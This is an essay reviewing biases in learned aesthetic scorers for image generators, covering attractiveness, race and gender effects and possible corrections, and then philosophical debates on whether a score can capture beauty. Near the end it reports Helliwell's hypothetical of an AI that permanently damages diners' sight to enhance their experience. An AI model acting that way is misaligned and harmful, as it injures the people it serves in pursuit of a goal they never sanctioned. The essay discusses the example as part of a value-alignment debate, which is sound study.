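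| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 99% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 0.1% |
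| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0% |

Cortès and Blanchard, who painted Paris street scenes, account for 376 of the roughly 2,400 top-rated images. If WikiArt files all their work under cityscapes, only 3.9 percent of the remaining cityscapes would reach 6.5, about the same as for landscapes. So the predictor may give high scores to a particular kind of picturesque boulevard more than to cities in general.

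A preference for recognisable, picturesque scenes describes the predictor's scores better than "photorealism", the more accurate name that Taylor and colleagues suggest for what it measures. Photorealism fits the low scores of Cubist and abstract work, but Impressionist paintings score as well as Realist ones, and Hokusai's work also scores well although it doesn't look photographic.

They also see a "male gaze" in the scores, meaning that the predictor gives higher scores to pictures of women made to please men. Their evidence is the high PMI of "woman" and "women". The results for paintings complicate this claim, because female nudes are the standard example of the male gaze in Western art, and only three of the 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher. The predictor could still score pictures of clothed women higher, but the audit did not compare portraits by sex.

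### Attractive faces

Preference models have a more specific bias. The 47 participants in Mannering and colleagues' ranking experiment tended to favour attractive faces even when asked only about image quality. The researchers then examined how this preference affects leaderboards, preference models and generated pictures.

Leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors pictures from two generators, ask which they prefer, and turn the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two generators have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

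P = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R₁ − R₂)/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 contests between real photographs and generated faces. From each set of four faces, they entered the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67 percent of the time, even though one would expect real photographs to be more realistic. When the photographs were the more attractive of the pair, they led by about 12 points.

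The second contest was more even from the start, with an average attractiveness gap of 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 34 in the first. Participants also rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, so putting a face first may have made it seem better looking. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that attractiveness can distort leaderboards, not as an estimate of how much it distorts any existing one.

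One test of the preference models used a program to edit 100 celebrity portraits. The program changed one of 40 labelled attributes at a time, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" or "attractive", by a random amount. The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For every model except ImageReward, no other attribute correlated more strongly with the score.

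An edit meant to change attractiveness can also change other things, such as how clean the image looks. On two sets of real photographs, which avoid this problem, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's labels for attractiveness, so attractiveness accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in the scores. The effect is modest, but tuning can amplify it.

The bias probably comes from the preference data. Several of these models were built from CLIP, which showed no comparable bias toward attractive faces. ImageReward, whose annotators were given the instructions that put the least weight on personal taste, had the weakest bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, makes a similar comparison for gender and ethnicity. It used FLUX to generate pictures of men and women of different ethnicities doing the same things, such as baking, and tested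 two versions of HPSv2 and PickScore alongside the original CLIP.

### Does the LAION predictor like attractive people?

Mannering and colleagues also tested the LAION predictor and found no clear pattern. The five strongest correlates of its scores were blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose (0.35), earrings (0.34), arched eyebrows (0.32) and a moustache (−0.31); "attractive" was not among them.

This can be consistent with the finding that captions mentioning women become more common above 6.5, because a scorer can rate pictures of women higher without rating attractive people higher. The list of attributes weakly supports that explanation, since earrings and arched eyebrows are more common among women in celebrity photographs and moustaches are more common among men. But if the predictor just gave female faces higher scores, we would expect "male" to be on the list with a negative correlation,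 and it is not. The two tests also used very different pictures. The edited portraits were close-ups of celebrities, while the captions belonged to paintings, fashion photographs and all sorts of other pictures from the web, where a picture of a woman may score highly because of something else in it, such as a misty landscape.

### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated the results for attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α, which ended up producing attractive faces instead of the unattractive ones requested, and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match the prompt, but its score rose in both cases even though the faces matched the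 prompt less.

Besides attractiveness, the adjustment changed the faces' apparent gender and age. Of 300 PixArt-α faces generated from this prompt and two others, 61 changed from male to female, according to a classifier, and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. When the researchers tuned a small face generator on PickScore, its faces also became younger and more often female, and many non-white faces turned white.

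Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same kind of search with more scorers. They started from pictures of people of different races and gave the generator a prompt that did not mention race, such as one for a doctor working in a hospital. After the search raised the HPS or ImageReward score, a classifier labelled the person as white in more than 80 percent of the pictures that had originally shown Black people. With ImageReward, over 39 percent of the pictures of women became pictures of men.

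This is the opposite of what happened to gender with HPSv2.1 in the other study. The scorers differed, and so did the prompts, which asked for faces in one study and people at work in the other. The prompts may matter because Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that scores for pictures of people in different jobs followed the share of women in each job in the United States. A scorer may therefore give higher scores to whoever is typical for the prompt, which would turn some female doctors into men even if the scorer didn't favor men in general.

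Raising a score could also make pictures more sexual. Raising PickScore increased the rate at which a classifier flagged sexual content by an average of 19 percent for women and 7 percent for men, even with prompts as ordinary as a person holding a phone. Raising the LAION predictor's score produced a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators tested.

### Beauty in generated people

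Preference models affect many generators, but users mostly see only the finished pictures. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They asked each for pictures of people from 14 racial, ethnic or national groups in eight occupations, without mentioning looks. They had 550 adults in the United States rate 1,374 generated and real faces from 1 to 7, with the hair, clothes and background cropped out. The real faces averaged 3.10. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, the generated faces averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

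Three automated measures of attractiveness gave less consistent results. Their average suggested that the gap between generated and real faces was shrinking with newer versions of the same generator. Midjourney's lead over real photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but human raters saw it grow from 0.97 points to 1.62. Alvero and colleagues suspect that measures trained on real photographs don't capture some of what people like in newer synthetic faces.

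The automated measures also produced a racial ranking. All three put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, but they disagreed about which group came first. One put white faces at the top and another put Korean faces there. The measures themselves may be biased. The main one was trained on ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces, so its training included no Black faces.

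Alvero and colleagues therefore applied the same measures to real photographs. On the main measure, white faces in the photographs scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces, compared with 0.61 among generated faces. If the gap came only from the measure taking a fixed amount off every Black face's score, it would be the same in both sets. The difference is good evidence that the generators add to the gap, though the measure might also raise a Black face's score less than a white face's for the same improvement. Ratings by people from each group would be more convincing.

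It is unclear how much of this comes from learned scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, before developers could tune with ImageReward or PickScore, and its faces already scored more than one standard deviation above real ones on all three automated measures. The web may contain enough flattering photographs to produce this effect, and the aesthetic filter used for the Stable Diffusion series may have selected more of them.

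Such faces may change how people judge one another. In a second experiment, 570 American adults assessed job applicants. Some saw profiles that included AI-generated faces, some saw retouched photographs, and some saw only unaltered ones. Everyone judged the same 12 real candidates. People who had seen the AI faces would have interviewed these candidates 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for people who had seen only unaltered photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight. The AI faces had been chosen for their exceptional looks, with an average rating of 5.75, so ordinary generated faces might have less effect or none. The experiment also does not show whether beauty or some other feature of the AI faces was responsible.

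*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic lookism" for systems that treat people better or worse because of their looks. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prompted two image generators with flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions of men, women and non-binary people. Sixty people living in Britain judged 1,200 of the pictures. They saw lighter skin in 86.5 percent and put 74 percent in a younger age group. Unflattering prompts, such as one for a wide nose, led to more sexualised pictures regardless of gender. The raters agreed well about skin tone but much less about whether a face seemed to have a beauty filter, so the skin tone result is more reliable than any claim about exaggerated beauty.

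### Raters in other countries

Nearly all these raters lived in the United States or Europe, but *CulturalFrames* (2025) recruited 390 annotators in ten countries, including Brazil, Chile, China, India, Iran, Japan and South Africa. They judged whether generated pictures met local expectations, some of which go beyond the prompt. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding should normally include a sacred fire, even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

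Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a preference model on these judgements. It picked the culturally preferred picture in 83.5 percent of pairs, compared with 76.8 percent for VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well pictures match their prompts, and 72.5 percent for GPT-4o. The comparison favours the new model because it was trained on other pairs from the same collection and the other two were not. Chang and Chen also removed the 9 percent of pairs with the smallest differences in human scores.

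Even so, the result suggests that a scorer trained on judgements from more countries can detect things that general-purpose scorers miss. It does not show that the new model is better at scoring beauty, because a wedding photo can be dull or gorgeous whether or not it includes the fire. A country is also a crude stand-in for a culture, as Chang and Chen acknowledge, and 32 annotators cannot represent India.

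The closest evidence on beauty itself is the comparison in which Japanese and Chinese students' average taste in art was much like that of the LAPIS raters. That is a reason not to assume that every narrow panel produces a badly skewed score. But those students rated artworks from a single collection, and none of these studies tested whether people in Lagos or Tehran like the pictures that the LAION predictor scores above 6.5. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing people there pairs of pictures, one from each side of the threshold and some of them local art, and counting how often they prefer the higher-scoring one.

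### More raters, corrected scores or labels?

The most obvious remedy is to recruit raters who better represent the people affected. This would help where a small group's habits have shaped a score, as with the few dozen volunteers who gave most of the ratings in one of LAION's datasets. It would not protect minority tastes, because the score would still be an average. Suppose a tenth of a representative panel gives Persian miniatures an 8 and everyone else gives them a 5. The miniatures would average 5.3, and a threshold of 6.5 would exclude them. A broader panel may not reduce the bias towards attractive faces either, if most people share it.

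Changing the question might help more in that case, since the bias was weaker when Mannering and colleagues asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. They also suggest having annotators describe and rate each picture before ranking it, as ImageReward's annotators did, which may make them look more carefully.

Developers can also correct a score after training. Mannering and colleagues replace a score S with

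Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where A is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to make the new score reveal as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. Suppose β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1. A very attractive face with A = 0.9 and a score of 10 drops to 9.2, while a plainer one with A = 0.3 and a score of 9.4 rises to 9.8 and overtakes it. On 9,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09.

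This correction takes little work and needs no new preference data, but it removes only the bias that someone has thought to measure. It also depends on a second model's attractiveness ratings, which are based on the judgments of its own group of raters. Mannering and colleagues did not test whether people find the corrected scores more accurate. If the score is meant to predict what people will choose, the correction could make it worse, because people do choose attractive faces. The correction makes sense only if the score is meant to measure something else, such as how well the picture is made.

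Taylor and colleagues reject the search for a better universal score and would prefer descriptive labels, which can record that a picture is photorealistic without implying that it is good. The AVA dataset already labels 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such labels, a developer could keep a fixed share of abstract paintings instead of losing them all to a score threshold, and an artist could look for a generator that suits her work. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will welcome this, since a company that wants to claim the best generator has little reason to publicize the styles in which a rival does better.

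Labels can be biased too. A model trained mostly on European art may recognise Cubism easily but give all African sculpture one label, much as the museum puts Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania in one department. Someone also has to decide how much of each style to keep, but others can see and dispute a developer's decision to keep "20 percent abstract". A score threshold of 6.5 removed every abstract painting in WikiArt without anyone having to decide that abstract art was worse.

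## Can a rule or a score capture beauty at all?

Better raters and corrected scores can help only if a score can capture beauty. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether any rule can settle what is beautiful. They were mostly thinking of critics' rules for poets and painters, but many of their arguments also apply to formulas and trained models.

The French critic Jean-Baptiste Dubos thought that people judge poems and pictures much as they judge food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* quotes his remark that nobody decides whether a stew is good by examining the proportions of its ingredients. People taste it, he says, and can tell whether it is good without knowing the cook's rules.

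### Kant on proof and agreement

Immanuel Kant set two conditions for a judgement of taste, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls subjectivity and universality. The judgement is subjective because it rests on a pleasure that the person feels, and universal because it claims that everyone else ought to agree. Someone who calls a palace beautiful expects agreement, while someone who says she likes a certain wine is only talking about herself, and Kant saw no problem if others disliked it.

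In 1790, Kant argued that no principle can compel someone to judge a thing beautiful. He imagines a friend reading him a poem that he doesn't enjoy. The friend cites famous critics and shows that the poem follows all their rules. Kant says he would stop his ears, and would sooner believe that the rules were wrong than base his judgement on them. A proof that the poem was beautiful would need a premise such as "every poem with these features is beautiful", and he would have no reason to accept that premise while listening to a poem that seemed to be a counterexample.

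If someone can't prove that a thing is beautiful, it is unclear what entitles them to expect agreement. Kant answers that the pleasure comes from a free play between imagination and understanding, two faculties everyone needs for ordinary knowledge, so everyone should be able to feel it. That makes it puzzling that people disagree so much. Kant could reply that they often mistake a private liking for a judgement of taste, perhaps because a colour charms them. But he gives no reliable way to tell who has made this mistake, so the reply is very hard to test. Surveys don't settle the matter either, because they measure how far people do agree, while Kant's claim is about whether people ought to agree.

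### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume also thought that beauty depends on feeling, but he considered some people's feelings a better guide than others'. In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", he retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

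Besides this delicacy, Hume's ideal judge has good sense, long practice, wide experience of other works and no prejudice. When such judges agree, their verdict is the standard of taste. A score could predict this standard if it learned from such judges. HPSv3's developers partly followed this approach by testing applicants for annotation work against professional artists. However, Hume wanted judges to return to an important work more than once because first impressions are hurried, while the annotators in HPSv3's published examples took less than ten seconds on average.

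The usual objection is that Hume argues in a circle, because we recognise good art by asking good judges and good judges by their liking for good art. Hume replies that practice and prejudice are matters of fact, which we can check without first knowing which works are best. This is convincing for practice but less so for delicacy, because we seldom have independent proof that a judge has perceived something real in a painting, like the key on a leather strap that proved the wine tasters right in Hume's example.

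In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who enjoys pulp thrillers should care that ideal judges prefer Henry James. One answer is that the judges have tried both, so their preference is evidence that she would find James more rewarding if she had their experience. But it is good evidence only if her taste would come to resemble theirs. Hume himself accepted that temperament and age cause differences in taste for which nobody is to blame. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age.

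*Objective Aesthetic Values in Art* (McGorrigan, 2015) defends a modern view related to Hume's. It holds that a work has an aesthetic value if and only if a human critic would experience it as having that value in the circumstances ideal for that work. Those circumstances vary, since a chapel ceiling is best seen in the chapel and a miniature from close up. On this view, a rating of a small image on a screen is good evidence about a painting only to the extent that the screen is a good place to see the painting.

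### Sibley's argument about "graceful"

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) distinguishes two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Noticing that it is serene or lacks balance takes taste, by which Sibley means the ability to notice such qualities rather than a personal preference. He calls words such as "serene", "graceful" and "beautiful" aesthetic terms.

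Sibley accepts that a vase is graceful because of ordinary features, such as the curve of its outline, but he denies that any list of such features is enough to establish that it is graceful. He contrasts "graceful" with "intelligent", which also has no strict definition. Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and with enough such achievements nobody could deny that the word applies. Similarly, an offer and an acceptance are enough for a contract unless something such as fraud cancels them, so once we rule out everything of that sort, we know there is a contract.

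"Delicate" works differently. Even if we are told that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved, lightly mottled and free of jarring features, we can still wonder whether it is delicate until we see it. Pale colours and slender shapes are typical of delicate things, but they are just as typical of insipid or washed-out ones. Regular metre can give one poem its strength and make another monotonous. Sibley did not think more precise descriptions would help, because the same shade can make one picture delicate and spoil another.

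Sibley allows some exceptions. A rule can exclude an aesthetic term, since a painting that consists only of a few pale bars on a fawn background cannot be garish. A rule can also support applying a term, as with glassware, where thinner often means more delicate. Sibley considers such positive rules marginal, but a critic could reply that we may not have found the others yet. In the experiment with 25 simple vases, width and curvature alone accounted for nearly all the variation in average liking. Sibley could answer that the vases differed only in those two ways, so other features could not interfere. They could interfere in Birkhoff's polygons, yet his formula gives mirror symmetry the same points in every polygon.

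### Beardsley's general criteria

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that criticism has general principles. In 1958 he proposed three criteria that always count in a work's favour: unity, complexity, and the intensity of its qualities, such as gloom or gaiety. More specific features can be merits in one work and defects in another. The drunken porter's jokes in *Macbeth* are a merit because they heighten the tension, but similar jokes might be a defect in another play because they release it. Intensity is good in both plays, and the jokes count for or against each play depending on how they affect it.

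Beardsley's unity and complexity resemble Birkhoff's order and complexity, but Beardsley, like Eysenck, treated complexity as a merit. Nobody can compute Beardsley's criteria directly from pixels, though, because seeing that a painting is unified often takes taste. His principles lead from aesthetic qualities to an overall verdict, whereas Sibley's argument concerns the step from ordinary features to aesthetic qualities. A formula for beauty would need both steps, so Beardsley could be right without making such a formula possible.

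Beardsley's criteria also have apparent counterexamples. A lullaby, for example, would hardly be better if it were more intense. He could reply that the extra force would clash with the gentle melody and reduce the song's unity, or that gentleness can itself be intense. Either reply may be correct, but if a defender can always find a loss of unity to explain a counterexample, the criteria are little help in judging the next song. They would be more useful if we could judge a song's unity without first deciding how good it is.

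### Dependence, prediction and justification

A simple argument seems to refute Sibley. If two vases are exactly alike in every other respect, it would be absurd to call one graceful and the other not. There can be no aesthetic difference without some other difference, a principle philosophers call supervenience. So some function must map a thing's other properties to its aesthetic ones. For black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, one could write this function as a table with 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) rows, one for each possible image, with a column marking whether it is graceful. A complete description of a graceful image would then be a sufficient condition for gracefulness.

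Sibley could accept this, because the condition would cover only exact copies, and someone would still need to look at the original first. The table doesn't have to contain any pattern that a critic could offer as a reason. The function may also need more than pixels as its input. In 1970 the philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a society without painting, whose artists made reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with surfaces that bulged and jutted. To that society, Picasso's flat version might seem cold and lifeless instead of violent. The same surface can therefore have different aesthetic properties depending on the kind of work it belongs to, and a model given only the image may lack that information.

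It helps to separate three claims:

- **Dependence:** a thing's beauty depends on its other features.
- **Prediction:** a person or a model can use those features to predict how people will rate it.
- **Justification:** the features used for the prediction give someone a good reason to judge the thing beautiful.

Even if a picture's beauty depends on its pixels, the function relating them might be too irregular to learn. The number of possible million-pixel colour photographs has about seven million digits, while AVA contains 255,000 photographs. Training a model on AVA therefore relies on the assumption that similar pictures usually deserve similar scores. Sibley, however, thought that a slight change might make all the difference. The success of learned predictors suggests that the assumption is often good enough for predicting average ratings, but it does not show that the scores are justified.

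Sibley describes a man who cannot see delicacy and wants to hide this, so he studies what other people say and works out rules. Suppose he has records of 200 cups, of which 100 are both pale and thin. People called 90 of those delicate, and 10 of the other 100. If he calls all the pale, thin cups delicate and no others, he will agree with other people about 180 of the 200 cups, or 90 percent. The correlation between his answers and theirs will be 0.8.

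Suppose a friend shows Martin one of the ten cups that are pale and thin but not delicate, and asks what he thinks. He calls it delicate, and gives the same reason he gives for the other 90. If the friend lies and agrees with him, he can't tell. Even when he is right, he has guessed that the cup is delicate rather than seen it. If he used his rule to tell a potter how to make the most delicate cup possible, he would ask for an ever paler and thinner one, and the result could easily be washed out.

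Martin's opinion might be worth having if he had more data. With 500 measurements, he might be right 99 percent of the time. A thermometer feels no heat, yet its reading is a good reason to believe that a room is warm. In the same way, a reliable score can justify the belief that a cup is delicate. But "justification" can also mean showing someone what makes the cup delicate, which is what a critic tries to do and a score does not.

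According to Sibley, critics help people see an aesthetic quality by pointing out a line or a patch of colour, using metaphors, making comparisons, repeating themselves and gesturing. They succeed if the listener comes to see the quality for herself. A language model that writes about a picture might succeed in the same way, whether or not it sees anything, because its comments could direct the viewer's attention to the right place, which a score of 6.5 can't do.

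The LAION predictor has one advantage over Martin, which is that CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. Such captions often include words like "elegant", so CLIP's embeddings may reflect some of their writers' taste as well as colour and shape. This could improve the predictions, but it also means the predictor relies on people who can see elegance. Sibley remarks that beings like the insensitive man would have no use for the concept of delicacy if they lived only among themselves.

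### Must one see a work to judge it?

Many philosophers would reject the comparison with a thermometer because of the acquaintance principle, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim named in 1980. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen states it as a demand that people base aesthetic judgements on their own direct experience of the object. Nguyen gives the example of Kate, who calls the film *Justice League* boring without having seen it, because she has seen other films from the same series and expects this one to be like them. She may well be right, but Nguyen would not accept her verdict. An aesthetic predictor does something similar when it scores a new picture by its resemblance to pictures that people have already rated.

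The principle fits how people talk. We take the pills a doctor prescribes, but it would be odd to call a piano solo brilliantly complex only because a jazz expert said so. Yet it seems reasonable to believe ancient writers that Phidias's statue of Zeus at Olympia was magnificent, even though nobody alive has seen it. Nguyen notes that the philosopher Jon Robson has argued that the intuition is about what we may assert rather than what we may believe. Others distinguish a bare verdict from a detailed description, which might let someone judge a painting by imagining it.

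Defenders of the principle can reply that believing a statue was magnificent is different from judging it so. But if "judgement" means a verdict reached by looking, the principle is close to true by definition. Someone who had only read a picture's score could not then claim to have judged the picture, but she could still believe the score or use it to decide what to look at, as people already use reviews to choose films.

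### Beauty for its effects and for itself

Even a perfectly accurate rating might record the wrong kind of value. A hospital may hang a landscape because it calms patients. If blue paint calmed them just as well, the hospital could take the picture down without losing anything it cared about, but someone who values the landscape's beauty for itself would still miss it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* describes a similar historical shift. People had valued artworks as accurate or skilful objects that might also serve religion or politics, but from the eighteenth century they paid more attention to beauty and aesthetic experience.

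In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that beauty is good even if nobody ever sees it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds without viewers, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. The usual reply is that we can't imagine the beautiful world without picturing it, so we bring in a viewer by accident. Moore later accepted that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. On a more moderate view, the experience of beauty is what matters for its own sake, and it needs both an object and someone to appreciate it.

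A rating records an effect on a viewer. The volunteers whose ratings trained the LAION predictor were asked how much they liked an image. In Kant's terms, this is closer to asking whether a wine is agreeable than whether a palace is beautiful. The model can score a picture nobody will ever see, but the score only estimates how people would respond if they saw it. Ratings can still be evidence of beauty valued for itself, because people may like a picture because they see that it is beautiful. But they may also like it because it shows a dog like their own, and the rating does not distinguish these reasons.

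Ratings also depend on when people give them. Suppose a woman rates one picture 8 on the first day and 5 after living with it for a year, while her rating of another rises from 6 to 9. A model trained on her first-day ratings would score the first picture higher, even though she came to like the second more.

### Nguyen on the point of judging

Nguyen thinks acquaintance is not enough. He imagines Brandon, who goes through museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks at every detail the guide mentions and accepts its verdict only once he sees the quality for himself, but he never looks at anything else or forms an opinion without help. He satisfies the acquaintance principle, and his opinions may be more reliable than Kate's, yet Nguyen considers his aesthetic life much poorer. Brandon does not meet a second demand, autonomy, which requires people to reach aesthetic judgements through their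 own abilities.

This is puzzling if the aim is to be right, because experts are right more often. Nguyen explains it by comparing art appreciation to playing a game. Marathon runners try to reach the finish line, but they adopt that goal for the sake of the running, so taking a taxi there would defeat the purpose. In the same way, people try to judge a painting correctly for the sake of looking, comparing and interpreting, which Nguyen calls engagement. They still have to aim at being correct, because otherwise they could imagine whatever they liked and would have no reason to study the details.

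The theory explains why people love works they never fully understand. If the purpose were to reach correct judgements, easy works would be better, because we could finish with them sooner. In Schmidhuber's theory the reward also comes from a process, but the process is learning to compress what one sees.

It also explains why some uses of scores seem wrong and others harmless. Nguyen imagines trying to settle an argument about the animated film *Paprika* by pointing out that 83 percent of critics on Rotten Tomatoes, a review site, liked it. Citing the figure would end the discussion without giving either person a reason to return to the film, as a good review might. But he doesn't object to using experts' recommendations to decide what to watch, and he thinks art historians may defer to others when they need correct facts. By the same reasoning, his argument hardly applies to a developer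 who filters two billion web images, since nobody was going to appreciate them one by one. It applies much better to a photographer who lets an app decide which of her pictures is best.

In *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing*, the philosopher Nick Riggle objects that Nguyen misunderstands the value of aesthetic beliefs and that his account conflicts with the restrictions on relying on other people's testimony. Someone who spends ten absorbing years on a mistaken interpretation of a novel illustrates the first objection. If engagement is the point, she has lost little, but she might feel that she had failed to understand the book. Nguyen could reply that she had to care sincerely about being right to be absorbed, so her disappointment is natural, like a runner's after losing a race. Still, it seems more plausible that understanding the novel was part of what she wanted all along.

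In a later essay, *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen suggests that aesthetic properties are partly a social construct that depends on people following the rules of appreciation. A model might still be able to predict them, since money is a social construct too and economists can often predict prices. But if Nguyen is right, a model that predicts aesthetic judgements depends on people continuing to look for themselves.

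### When the number replaces the value

Nguyen's other argument is about value capture, in which a simple number displaces a rich value. A person may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern* applies the idea to machine learning, describing how people tacitly adopt the simplified values that systems measure and feed back to them.

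Value capture differs from Goodhart's law. When a call centre pays staff per call, its managers still want problems solved, so they can notice that the measure has failed. If a photographer comes to care about her aesthetic score for its own sake, she no longer has the earlier standard she would need to notice a loss. She may stop taking the dark, grainy pictures she used to love and sincerely think her work has improved.

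A score might improve a beginner's taste. She may not know what she likes, and the score could teach her to avoid crooked horizons and muddy light. Scores also let people compare thousands of pictures, which no one could do with essays. And if she now values the score, it is hard to say that she is worse off by her own standards. Nguyen answers that people need to adapt their values to their own lives and experience, while a common metric has to be the same for everybody. That is a good reason to worry about a score that someone can't adjust or ignore, but a weaker reason to worry about one that she consults occasionally. How often aesthetic scores capture people's values is an empirical question, and the students who were inclined to trust a camera app over their own taste are only slight evidence that it happens.

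### Should machines share human taste?

The value alignment problem is how to make sure that powerful AI systems share human values. Researchers who discuss it usually have moral values in mind. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem as normally stated also covers aesthetic values, and that full alignment with them would be undesirable. She supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" view that AI should share some human values but not all of them.

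In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Alice Helliwell explains how a machine's taste might come to differ from ours. Some image-recognition systems rely more on texture than people do, and less on shape. If such a system learned that people love landscapes, it might conclude that they like green rather than trees, and produce a lot of green. A system might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep making almost the same picture, each time with a change too small to interest us.

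Helliwell thinks that some of these differences could lead to new aesthetic values, even though they sound like faults. Much of the public once disliked Van Gogh's paintings, and an AI that gave people of his time only what they already liked would never have produced anything like them. She mentions that some artists deliberately explored the weirdness of early AI images, with their extra fingers and misplaced features. Vlaad (2026) makes the related argument, in a doctoral thesis, that artists can exploit a system's biases to give their work an aesthetic feature called misalignment.

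One objection is that Van Gogh did not create new values. He may have shown people something they could already value but had not noticed, in which case a fully aligned machine could have done the same. Helliwell replies that this would make little practical difference. A system learns human values from what people say and choose, so it could not detect a value that nobody had shown signs of having. A preference model trained on the choices of concertgoers in 1912 would probably have given Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* a low score, whichever account of its value is correct.

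A more serious objection is that most departures from human taste are bad. PickScore's bias toward purple and HPSv2's toward red are misalignments with no evident artistic benefit. Van Gogh had human eyes and had studied other painters closely, so people were much more likely to find value in his experiments on a second look than in a machine's random errors. Helliwell does not claim that misalignment is always good. In one of her own examples, an AI learns that people enjoy eating in dark restaurants because it sharpens their other senses, and decides to improve the experience by permanently damaging their sight.

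Helliwell also accepts that people who use image generators today may want them to share their taste. Guo and colleagues cite her in their own argument against tuning every generator to a single standard of beauty. If a generator did produce something both strange and valuable, a score trained on existing taste would probably rank it low, so people would have to find it by looking at the images themselves.
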